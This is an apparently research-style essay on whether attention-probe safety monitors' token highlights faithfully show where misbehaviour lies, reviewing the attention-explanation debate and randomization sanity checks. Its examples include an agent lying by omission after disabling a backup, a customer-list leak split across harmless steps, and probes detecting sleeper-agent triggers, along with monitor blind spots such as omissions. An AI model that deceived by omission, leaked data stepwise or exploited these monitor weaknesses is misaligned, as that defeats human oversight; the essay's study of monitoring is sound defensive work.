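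A highlight on the answer is arguably in the right place here, since the false sentence is the lie. But someone reading only that sentence could not tell the lie from the truth. The probes may not be able to either, and may instead be detecting something that accompanies lying. For example, the dishonest version of the prompt also tells the assistant that it badly needs a high reward, and a probe might respond to that. When the scenario stayed fixed and only the answers differed, none of the five probes scored above 0.706.

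Barez and colleagues describe a starker case. Researchers tested a linear probe on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its prompt, such as the year 2024 instead of 2023. The probe read only the final token of the input, yet it detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. A highlight on that token would be faithful to what the probe read, but it wouldn't show where the trigger was.

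### Problems without a single location

In the examples so far, the misbehaviour was at a specific place in the text, even when the highlight missed it. That may not always be the case, and there is evidence from a simpler problem, in which people tried to mark toxic language by hand. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 5*, took online comments that most raters had already judged toxic and asked crowd workers to highlight the words responsible. Workers could highlight nothing if they thought the comment was not toxic or that all of it was.

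Agreement among the workers was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61 on a first sample of 35 comments (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Of the 7,939 comments in the training set, 485 ended up with no toxic span, according to *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), a paper from one of the competing teams. A character counted as toxic only if a majority of workers had highlighted it, so some of those comments may have no span only because workers picked different words. But the organizers accept that a comment can be toxic without containing a toxic span, and that a harmless comment can contain words that are toxic elsewhere.

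Attention weights sum to one for any text, so an attention heatmap cannot leave every token unmarked. The closest it can come to indicating no particular location is to shade all tokens equally.

An agent lies by omission if it switches off the backup and then replies only "Done! I removed the duplicates". Every word of that reply is true, but it leaves out the backup. If the monitor also reads the log of the agent's actions, it can locate the act by flagging the command that switched off the backup, but the deceit is in the mismatch between the log and the reply.

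In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave language models a document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. They also tested three of the models on finding inserted lines, and these models did far worse on missing ones. They suggest this is because attention matches a query against a key at each token, and a missing line has no key. When they put a placeholder at each gap, scores rose by 35.7% on average. Their argument applies directly to attention pooling, where q·hₜ can only be computed if token t exists. But nobody can add placeholders to a suspicious reply without already knowing what is missing.

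The models in that test are now old, and the gap has narrowed. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had models review lists of acceptable answers. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters caught errors in the listed answers six to seven times as often as they caught omissions. For a frontier model, the ratio was 1.4 to 1.5. The paper attributes the smaller gap to a greater willingness to add entries rather than a better ability to find the missing ones.

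Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in models that check AI-written medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. They paired each flawed note with a clean version and measured how often the judge scored the flawed one lower. The rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where 0.5 is chance.

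It helped to list the facts that the consultation established and look for each one in the note. A flag from this procedure identifies the missing fact and how serious its absence is, rather than a position in the text. This is arguably the only useful way to locate an omission, but the procedure caught only 24.6% of the notes with omissions, at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%.

A probe might do better than those judges because it reads activations rather than text. If the language model represents the fact it is leaving out, the activations for the words it does write could carry some trace of that. A highlight would then mark where the model was omitting something, but the analyst would still have to work out what.

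A plan can also spread its harm over steps that are each harmless. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a test folder on Monday, gives the contractors' group access to that folder on Tuesday, and adds an outside address to the group on Wednesday. Each step is routine, but together they leak the list. Removing any one of them would prevent the leak, so all three are equally good candidates for the problem's location. The high-stakes conversations discussed earlier may be similar, which is why Bajwa and Poesio ran their probe on every speaker's words in them.

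If a monitor catches the leak, its highest token values may well be on Wednesday's step, because the language model has read all three steps only by then and could combine them in one activation. That highlight would be faithful, but an analyst who reads only the highlighted line would see an agent adding an address to a group and close the case without finding the leak.

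## Do attention weights show which words a model used?

In 2019 and 2020, several years before attention probes became safety monitors, researchers in natural language processing argued about whether attention heatmaps were faithful, meaning whether they showed which words a model had used. Papers of the time often coloured the heavily weighted words in a text and presented them as the reason for the model's output. Tests from both sides of the argument are still in use. For example, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a classifier that predicts which laws apply to a court case. The researchers defend its sentence weights with an argument from 2019, then check them by removing the top-weighted sentences and seeing whether the prediction changes.

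### Classifiers with one attention layer

Most of the models in the dispute were small text classifiers built around a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text one word at a time and updates a running memory. It makes one pass in each direction and combines the two memories into a vector for each word, called a hidden state. A single attention layer then uses a softmax to give each hidden state a weight and takes the weighted average, which an output layer turns into a prediction.

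From the hidden states onward, this classifier is nearly the same as an attention probe. With two classes, its score is again a sum of weights times values. But each hidden state mixes in words from both sides, while a chatbot's activation takes in only earlier text. Researchers also trained the LSTM together with the attention layer, so the LSTM could learn to move evidence between words in whatever way helped it predict the label. Training a probe, by contrast, doesn't change the underlying language model.

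### Agreement with other measures of importance

If attention weights show which words matter, they should roughly agree with other ways of measuring that. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) checked this on ten datasets, including film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge notes and question answering. They compared the weights with two other measures. The gradient measures how much the prediction changes when a word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out importance measures how much the prediction changes when they delete the word and run the whole model again.

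They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. They also trained classifiers whose encoder processes each word by itself, so the hidden states contain no context. The table gives average correlations with the attention weights. Where there are two classes, the averages are for the positive class.

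| Dataset | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out | Word-by-word encoder, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Diabetes in discharge notes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Type of anemia in discharge notes | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.37 means that the weights and the gradients rank about two in three word pairs the same way, compared with half by chance. The weights therefore contain some information, but much less than a heatmap suggests. Jain and Wallace attribute the weak agreement to the LSTM, which computes weights from hidden states that every word may have influenced, while the heatmap shows those weights on the original words. The much higher agreement for the word-by-word encoder supports their explanation.

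Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than the attention weights agreed with leave-one-out, by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace use this gap to answer the possible objection that most words in a review hardly matter, so their order is noise that lowers τ. They argue that such noise should lower τ equally for every comparison. They concede that the weights might still agree with the other measures on the top few words, which are the ones people look at in a heatmap. They also don't treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as the truth about what a model used.

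### Removing the top-weighted items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim. They examined only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states that the attention layer combines, not whether they identify the words the model used. They deleted a state from the weighted average, as with "Done" in the four-token example, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed.

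Their classifiers sorted questions into ten topics and predicted ratings from reviews. Some pooled words into sentences and then sentences into a document, and others pooled all the words at once. In the sentence-based models with recurrent encoders, they compared removing the top-weighted sentence with removing another sentence chosen at random. In 8% to 12% of cases, only removing the top-weighted sentence changed the decision, and the reverse was rarer. But in 84% to 90% of cases neither removal did, even though most of these documents had ten or fewer sentences.

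Part of the reason is redundancy. If three sentences of a question are about basketball, any one of them is enough to classify it as sports. So Serrano and Smith removed items one at a time, starting with the highest weight, until the decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random ranking, a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and a ranking by that gradient times the weight.

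Removing words in order of attention weight often changed the decision in fewer removals than a random order did, but it generally took more removals than going by gradient. In 10 of the 16 models with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention was. In models that pooled hundreds of words, the decision often didn't change until many words with tiny weights had been removed. A heatmap of such a text would highlight a few words that the decision didn't depend on.

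In 14 of the 24 models, however, removing the single item with the highest gradient changed the decision less often than removing the one with the highest attention weight. In all 24, removing the item with the highest gradient times weight changed the decision more often than removing the one with the highest weight.

For a probe, the derivative of the score s with respect to the weight aₜ is the token value vₜ, so ranking tokens by gradient is the same as ranking them by value, and ranking by gradient times weight is the same as ranking by contribution. If Serrano and Smith's results hold for probes, a heatmap of contributions should predict the effect of deletions better than a heatmap of weights.

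The encoder mattered here too. With a convolutional encoder, which lets each word see only two neighbours on either side, decisions changed after far fewer removals than with a recurrent one. With no encoder, they changed after fewer still, and the attention weights ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that the recurrent encoders had learned to spread evidence from a few informative words across many hidden states. When evidence is spread this way, removing a few states has little effect, whatever their weights.

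Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised weights instead. They biased the attention of small text-generating language models towards articles, prepositions and punctuation, which increased the attention on those tokens by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model predicted text no better or worse than before, a 3-billion-parameter Llama showed some signs of harm, and the effects on a fourth model roughly cancelled out. This evidence is fairly weak because the Llama results rest on two random seeds each, and because Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens but looked for changes in behaviour at distances of 40 to 90 tokens.

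### Other weights, same prediction

*Attention is not Explanation* shows that a classifier can make the same prediction when its attention is moved to a different word. In the paper's best-known example, a classifier gave a negative film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with its attention on "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights, concentrated on "was", that gave the same 0.01 in the same model. Shuffling the original weights at random typically moved the prediction by only 0.006.

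For each text, they then kept the hidden states fixed and searched for alternative weights that differed as much as possible from the real ones but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two sets of weights are identical and reaches its maximum of 0.69 if no word has weight in both. For many texts in every dataset, they got close to the maximum. The main exception was discharge notes that the model classified as showing diabetes. A few words in those notes are near-certain evidence, and taking the weight off them changed the prediction.

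The search succeeds because many different sets of weights give nearly the same score. In the four-token example, "Done" and "off" hold 85% of the weight and the score is 0.76. Moving three quarters of the weight to "duplicates" and one quarter to "backup" gives −0.75 + 1.5 = 0.75, which is nearly the same score with no weight on either of the original top tokens. With 100 tokens, 99 weights can be chosen freely, and keeping the score fixed removes only one of those choices.

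The tolerance is also looser than it sounds. If the model assigns a review a probability of 0.01, any attention weights that keep the probability below 0.02 count as leaving the prediction unchanged. The score before the sigmoid starts at about −4.6, and it can rise to about −3.9 or fall by any amount.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not this experiment. One of their objections is that the model could not have used those weights. Jain and Wallace chose new weights for each text separately, but a real attention layer computes its weights for every text from the same parameters, which are learned together with the rest of the model.

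This objection can be made precise for a probe, whose weights on a text come from the products q·hₜ. If the text has fewer tokens than the activations have entries (8,192 in Llama-3.3-70B) and the activations are linearly independent, one can choose q to produce any set of positive weights on that text. But the probe uses the same q for the whole training set, and a q that puts the weight on "was" in one review will produce different weights, probably useless ones, on the next thousand reviews.

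Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that attention scores provide *an* explanation, which need not be the only one, so a second set of weights does not make the first false. This objection works if the aim is a plausible account of the decision. They grant that the alternatives should worry someone who wants the one faithful account.

So they trained a complete second model for each dataset, with a loss that rewarded it for matching the first model's predictions and for weighting the words differently. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.

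| Dataset | F1, original | F1, second model | Average change in prediction | Divergence of the weights (maximum 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

Alternative attention weights exist even when one set of parameters has to produce them for every text, although they are less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace found. When Wiegreffe and Pinter pushed harder for different weights, the results differed by dataset. On IMDB, a second model reached a divergence of 0.615 and still had an F1 of 0.905. On Diabetes, the F1 had dropped to 0.690 by the time the divergence was 0.646. This supports Jain and Wallace rather more than the reply's title suggests, at least for film reviews, where an equally accurate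 model can have a mostly different heatmap.

Still, that second model was trained specifically to be different, which ordinary models are not. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore retrained the standard model in the ordinary way with eight random seeds, the numbers that set its starting parameters. On the short film reviews, the weights were similar each time, even though adversarial training had found very different ones with almost no loss of accuracy. So accurate alternatives can exist that ordinary training does not find. For discharge notes without diabetes, the weights varied a lot from seed to seed even without adversarial training. This makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found for those notes less impressive, but it also makes the heatmaps less trustworthy.

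Stable weights aren't necessarily faithful. Eight seeds could all learn to park spare weight on full stops.

### Whether the weights do any work

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether these classifiers needed learned attention weights by training the same model with every word's weight fixed to be equal. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on Anemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. On the other three datasets it fell by less than 0.01. They dropped the two news datasets from further tests on the grounds that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

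One of those two tasks uses the hockey and baseball posts, where Jain and Wallace found their lowest correlations. Some of the strongest evidence against attention therefore comes from a task where attention contributed little. But the other task, sorting business from world news, had ordinary correlations, so this doesn't explain the general pattern.

Many safety monitors do poorly on the equal-weights test, since mean pooling often matched or beat attention pooling in the comparisons described earlier. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also reports that attention probes on two safety datasets did consistently worse than matched linear probes with mean pooling, by large margins in AUROC. Balancing the classes in training helped substantially. The paper's explanation is that an attention probe must learn which tokens to pool, and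 when examples of one class are rare, it gets little training signal about which tokens matter for that class.

Even if a monitor would have been just as accurate with equal weights, it may still be using the unequal weights it learned, and a picture of how much each token contributed can still be faithful. But the test undermines the hope that training had to find the right tokens for the monitor to be accurate.

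In their remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that sees each word without context, and forced it to average the words using attention weights taken from another model. If those weights mark important words, they should improve the network's predictions.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
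| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Second model trained to weight differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simple network on all four datasets, more than the weights it learned for itself. The weights from the adversarially trained models were mostly poor guides, and on both sets of film reviews they were much worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this to mean that ordinary attention learns something about which words matter that an adversary cannot easily fake.

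That seems right, but the test has a loophole. The LSTM has read the whole text before it assigns any weights, so the weights can encode its prediction as well as the importance of each word. For example, an LSTM could put all its weight on a comma when it classifies a review as positive and on a full stop when it classifies the review as negative. The simple network would soon learn to predict the class from the punctuation mark and would score as well as the LSTM, but the heatmaps would be useless. Real weights are surely less extreme, but a good result on this test still doesn't prove that the highlighted words contained the evidence.

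### Methods built for the purpose

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question why researchers use attention as an explanation at all. In most of this literature, the goal is to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods are designed for that goal. Some multiply the gradient at each word by the word's input vector, some trace the output back through the network layer by layer, and some delete words and measure how the output changes. These methods typically cover the whole computation from input to prediction, while attention weights describe one intermediate step, where information from different words may already have mixed. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients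 themselves.

Convenience is also a weak reason to use attention weights instead of gradients, because computing the gradient takes one line of code in a standard software framework and a single backward pass through the model.

They also discuss an objection by Vashishth and colleagues, who argue that the dispute was based on the wrong task. Random attention weights barely hurt a text classifier, but a translation system gets much worse with equal weights, so findings from classification may not apply where attention is crucial. This objection might support using attention heatmaps for translation, but it doesn't support using them for monitors, which are text classifiers.

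Saliency methods also have problems, as Bastings and Filippova acknowledge. Deleting a word produces text unlike the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange and not because the word mattered. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared gradient-based and attention-based methods on Llama-3.1-8B and reports that every method except its own did much worse on film reviews, where the sentiment is spread over many words. In many of the exchanges a monitor flags, the problem may also be spread over many words.

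The best case for attention since then comes from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), a paper on how to identify the earlier tokens that influenced a sentence a language model wrote. A language model has many attention heads in every layer, and the usual shortcut is to average all their weights. That works for some models and fails badly for others. In one example of why it fails, the small model Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head puts its weight on "27", "21" and "25", the distances of his three field goals, while other heads put theirs on seemingly unrelated parts of the article.

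Their method, AT2, learns how much weight to give each attention head. For each of 2,000 training examples, they removed a random half of the earlier text 32 times and recorded how the probability of the model's sentence changed. They then fitted one coefficient per head so that the weighted sum of attention predicts those changes. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but needs to be done just once. On a new text, AT2 only combines attention weights, which takes less than half the time of a single run.

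They tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They measured how far the probability of the sentence fell after removing the five highest-scoring pieces of text, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat plain averaging and gradients, and roughly matched a method that needs at least 32 extra runs for every new text. Coefficients fitted on a generic dataset worked about as well as ones fitted on the task itself. In a question-answering test, deleting the passages that AT2 scored low improved the model's answers.

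*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that both measures favour methods based on removing text. AT2 learns from removals, so it benefits. But if influence means the effect of removing text, a good method should predict that effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that AT2 has a more basic limit. It adds up the separate effects of tokens and misses interactions between them, so it would do poorly on three steps that are harmless alone but together leak a customer list.

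AT2 shows that attention weights calibrated against real deletions can predict influence. It does not support inferring influence from a heatmap of raw weights.

### What carries over to a probe

The effect of each activation on the score is easier to work out for a probe than for the LSTM classifiers. Like the word-by-word models, a probe pools its readings without mixing them further, and a formula gives the effect of removing any one reading. Kramár and colleagues pass each activation through a small neural network before pooling, but the network processes one token at a time, so the score still splits exactly into one contribution per token and head.

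Here the contest between attention and saliency mostly disappears. Multiplying the gradient at an activation by the activation itself, with the weights held fixed as in Jain and Wallace's experiments, gives

aₜ(w·hₜ) = aₜvₜ

which is the token's contribution. If the weights may change too, the result gains a second term, aₜ(vₜ − v̄)(q·hₜ), where v̄ is the weighted average of the values. Either way, an engineer who has the weights also has everything needed to compute something better than the weights.

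For questions about words, a probe is closer to the LSTM, because an entire language model has already mixed context into the activations the probe reads. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (*LLMs Explain't*, 2026) tried to read relations between words, such as "dog" and "Labradoodle", from language models' attention maps, but gave up because of this mixing.

The mixing may be less harmful when the monitor reads a chatbot's activations. Serrano and Smith's recurrent encoders learned to spread evidence about the label because they were trained on that label. A chatbot mixes tokens to predict text, and nobody trains it to spread evidence of a cyberattack across its activations for a monitor. That evidence may end up concentrated or spread out. The 2019 experiments can't show which, so each monitor needs its own measurement.

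The argument from alternative weights reveals little about a particular probe, because nearly any probe would give the same score on one text with some other set of weights. Training a second probe is far more informative, and it takes little compute because only q and w need training and the activations can come from storage. If the second probe matches the monitor's scores on new data but highlights different tokens, each probe's contributions still accurately describe that probe, but the labels don't determine where the problem is, just as they didn't determine whether it was in the dangerous passage or in "Sure, I can help with that".

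Random seeds raise a similar but milder issue. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio train their attention probe with three seeds and average the scores, following McKenzie and colleagues. Averaging is sensible for accuracy, but each text then has three sets of token weights. If those sets differ, a heatmap of their average may show a pattern that none of the three probes used.

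AT2 is of little use for a probe with one head, because a single coefficient rescales every token's weight without changing their order. With eight heads, it could learn a coefficient for each head. But the values already determine how much each head's weights affect the score, so this calibration would be useful mainly for tracing the score back to words.

Bastings and Filippova's advice still looks right for that job. A monitor that runs on all of a company's traffic has to use little compute, but an analyst opens only the few conversations it flags. For those, one backward pass through the language model, or a few dozen runs with different sentences deleted, is a small expense compared with the analyst's time.

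## What can randomization tests prove about highlighted tokens?

In a randomization test, an engineer erases what a model has learned and checks whether its heatmap changes. If the heatmap stays the same, it didn't show what the model had learned. These tests come from research on image classifiers, where some popular heatmaps turned out to depend very little on the trained network. With some changes, engineers can run the same tests on a monitor's token weights.

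### Two ways to erase what a network learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested heatmaps that colour the pixels an image classifier supposedly relied on. Their first test replaces the network's trained parameters with random numbers and redraws the heatmap for the same image. In one version, they randomized all the parameters at once, which leaves an untrained network of the same design. In a second, they started with the output layer and randomized one more layer at a time down to the input. In a third, they randomized each layer separately and left the others trained, to see which layers a heatmap depends on.

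For the second test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of them. A network can only do this by memorizing the labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They argue that if a heatmap stays the same when the network is retrained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it never explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

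They ran the parameter test on Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and both tests on small networks that classify handwritten digits and clothing. They measured similarity by rank correlation, once with each pixel's sign (whether it counts for or against the class) and once without. For photographs they added two measures designed for images, including the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch.

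| Method | How it makes the heatmap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | measures how the class score changes with each pixel | changes, passes |
| GradCAM | uses gradients to combine the feature maps of the last convolutional layer | changes, passes |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | multiply a gradient, or an average of gradients, by the pixel values | signs change, outlines stay |
| Guided Backpropagation | computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back | hardly changes, fails |
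| Guided GradCAM | multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps | hardly changes, fails |

Adebayo and colleagues applied Guided Backpropagation to a network trained on children's X-rays and to the same network with random weights, and could hardly tell the two heatmaps apart. The methods with mixed results could also mislead an analyst. With integrated gradients on a photograph of a bird, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the bird's outline was still visible after several more randomization steps.

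### Why an untrained network can draw a convincing picture

An edge detector is an image-processing routine that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no classifier or training data, so its output doesn't depend on what a network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with the heatmaps and found that it looked strikingly like those from Guided Backpropagation. The edges also tend to fall on the object in the photograph. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird and knows that the classifier answered "bird" will easily believe that the outline explains the answer.

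They worked out why this happens in a tiny network with one convolutional filter. The network sets the filter's negative outputs to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the filter's outputs in the surrounding 3×3 block are positive. In a uniform area that pattern is the same everywhere, so the heatmap is flat. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the heatmap even if the filter is random.

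Multiplying a heatmap by the input has a similar effect. The background pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are zero, so the product is also zero there, and what remains has the shape of the digit. The image still dominated the product in an experiment that replaced the gradient with random numbers.

### Whether a failure condemns the method

In the digit images, there is nothing to highlight except the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a trained and an untrained network could therefore produce similar heatmaps even if the method works perfectly. The dataset is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images it is tested on. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar problem with the standard photographs, which mostly show one centred object.

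So they built tasks in which a trained network should respond to something an untrained network would not single out. In one, the network had to decide whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image could contain a digit and an added shape, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. In a third, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label.

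Guided Backpropagation passed the randomization test on all of these tasks. In the espresso example, its heatmap covered both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. Yona and Greenfeld compared the heatmaps mainly by eye, but the differences they show are large. They accept that a heatmap should depend on the model but worry that this requirement is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both meet it on their tasks.

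The X-ray heatmap still fails, because it would have looked the same whatever that network had learned. But a failure is better understood as a result about a method applied to a particular model and dataset. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) found the same dependence on the model in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They scored how much the heatmaps from four methods changed when they randomized three object detectors. All four methods scored 7 on one detector and 5 on another. On the third, integrated gradients scored 5 and Guided Backpropagation scored 1. Guided Backpropagation did well on the first detector partly because that network lacks the units whose negative gradients the method discards, so the method works like a plain gradient there. The scores come from visual ratings of only 15 detections, but they are a good reason to run the test on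 the monitor in use rather than trust a method's reputation.

### Noise passes, and large activations survive

Guided Backpropagation does worse than gradients on randomization tests. But it did substantially better when Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) blurred the most highlighted patches of an image and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell, as they report in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*.

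They trace part of the contradiction to the similarity measure, SSIM, which depends on the covariance between two heatmaps. That covariance is zero on average if one heatmap is noise, so a method that colours pixels at random gets nearly the best possible result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the parameters may be noise too.

Another cause is the cascade, which randomizes the top of the network while the lower layers still produce their trained activations. Large activations tend to stay influential whatever the weights above them. Suppose a neuron has two equally large groups of inputs, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. If the neuron's weights are random and the first group pushes it up, a theorem in the paper implies that the chance of the second group pushing it up more is at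 most about 3%. A faithful heatmap of the randomized network should therefore still show many of the same regions.

Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a network with skip connections, its class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones. An accurate heatmap should hardly change if the model's output hardly changes. They recommend using randomization only to check whether the heatmap responds at all, not to rank methods.

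Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One version averages the heatmaps of 50 slightly altered copies of an image, which removes some of the noise before the comparison. Another randomizes the whole network and measures how much the entropy of the heatmap's values rises, so it needs no similarity measure. This version ranks Guided Backpropagation above plain gradients, the reverse of the 2018 result.

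Hedström and colleagues found that the revised tests were generally more reliable than the original, but no version scored above 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The heatmaps from every method they tried changed at least somewhat under randomization. Every method therefore passes the yes-or-no check, so the check is little help in choosing between them.

### Text classifiers

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the cascade on a BERT model that judges whether short film reviews are positive. They used integrated gradients with and without the multiplication by the input. On photographs, the version with the multiplication kept about twice as much similarity to the original heatmap as the version without it. On text, the median similarity fell to near zero for both versions as soon as the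 top layer was randomized. Training on shuffled labels also changed which words stood out.

Their explanation is that a pixel is a number people can see, while a token is a long vector they can't. To get one importance score per token, they add up the scores of all the vector's entries. Positive and negative scores largely cancel in this sum, which removes the input's own pattern. They checked only about ten examples, but the reasoning should apply to a probe, whose token value w·hₜ is also a sum over thousands of entries. It applies less well to token weights, because the softmax can give nearly all of the weight to one token with an unusually large sum.

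### Scrambling a monitor's query

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience study in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond. The paper warns that probing and heatmap methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, and recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative. For a monitor's highlights, one alternative is that they depend almost entirely on the activations rather than on the trained query.

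To test this, an engineer can replace the query q with a random vector, leave everything else alone and redraw the heatmaps. The random vector should have the same length as the trained one, since a longer query makes the softmax sharper. The engineer should not use the query's starting value from training instead. EleutherAI starts the query at zero, which gives a flat heatmap, so any uneven trained heatmap would pass automatically. If the heatmap shows contributions instead of weights, the engineer should scramble the value vector w too, because otherwise the trained values could legitimately keep the same tokens red.

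If replacing the trained query with a random one usually leaves the highlights unchanged, they reflect the activations and not what the query learned. If the highlights change, the trained query matters, but this test is very easy to pass. The formula for the weights contains the query, so almost any change to the query will change them.

The highlights are most likely to stay the same where a few activations are far larger than the rest. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes such massive activations in language models. A few tokens have extreme values in a few vector entries, and their vectors stay nearly constant across layers. These tokens are often also attention sinks, which draw a large share of the language model's attention regardless of their meaning.

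A random query usually gives a token with a massive activation either most of the weight or almost none. Suppose one activation in a text of 100 tokens is 50 times as long as the others. For a random q, the product q·hₜ is as likely to be negative as positive, and its typical size is proportional to the length of hₜ. If the products for ordinary tokens are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the product for the massive token has a standard deviation of 50. That token then gets more than half of all the weight in about 46% of draws and less than 1% in about half. A single random query could give either result, so the engineer should use about a hundred. A trained heatmap with most of its red on a massive token is suspicious, because random queries produce the same picture almost half the time.

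This prediction is untested for safety monitors. The closest support is a theorem by Binder and colleagues, but it concerns image networks without a softmax. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that attention sinks consistently appear in the layers after massive activations begin, which is consistent with the idea that large activations attract attention weight, although the queries in that case are trained. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the most strongly activated token changes more often between adjacent layers in models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, so whether the prediction holds may depend on the model and the layer.

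Some monitors would avoid the problem. The attention probe in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* gives weights only to a chosen set of tokens, so a token outside that set gets no weight, even if it has a massive activation. Rescaling the activations before training would also help.

### Scrambling the language model

Applying the 2018 parameter test literally would mean keeping the trained q and w and randomizing the language model that supplies the activations. This would be nearly useless because the directions that q and w learned would no longer mean anything, so the highlights would change no matter how the monitor worked.

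A better randomization test is to train a new probe on the randomized model's activations, using the real labels. The randomized model still gives every word its own random vector, and its skip connections carry that vector up through the layers. The new probe can therefore learn which words tend to occur in harmful conversations, but it can't use anything the language model learned about their meaning in training.

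If the new probe highlights the same tokens as the monitor, a list of suspicious words would explain the monitor's highlights. That might be acceptable when the highlighted text is the name of a nerve agent. It would be worrying when the text is "switched off the nightly backup", because switching off a backup is misbehaviour only if nobody asked for it. If the highlights differ, the monitor's highlights depend on something the language model learned, though the test doesn't show what.

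Randomizing only one layer of the language model is less informative. Skip connections carry most of the information past that layer, as in the image networks that Binder and colleagues studied, so even a faithful heatmap might barely change.

### Shuffling the conversation labels

The label test takes little compute for a monitor because the language model isn't retrained. An engineer shuffles the labels among the training conversations, retrains q and w on stored activations, and compares the two monitors' heatmaps on new conversations. If the same tokens are highlighted, they receive weight for reasons unrelated to the labels.

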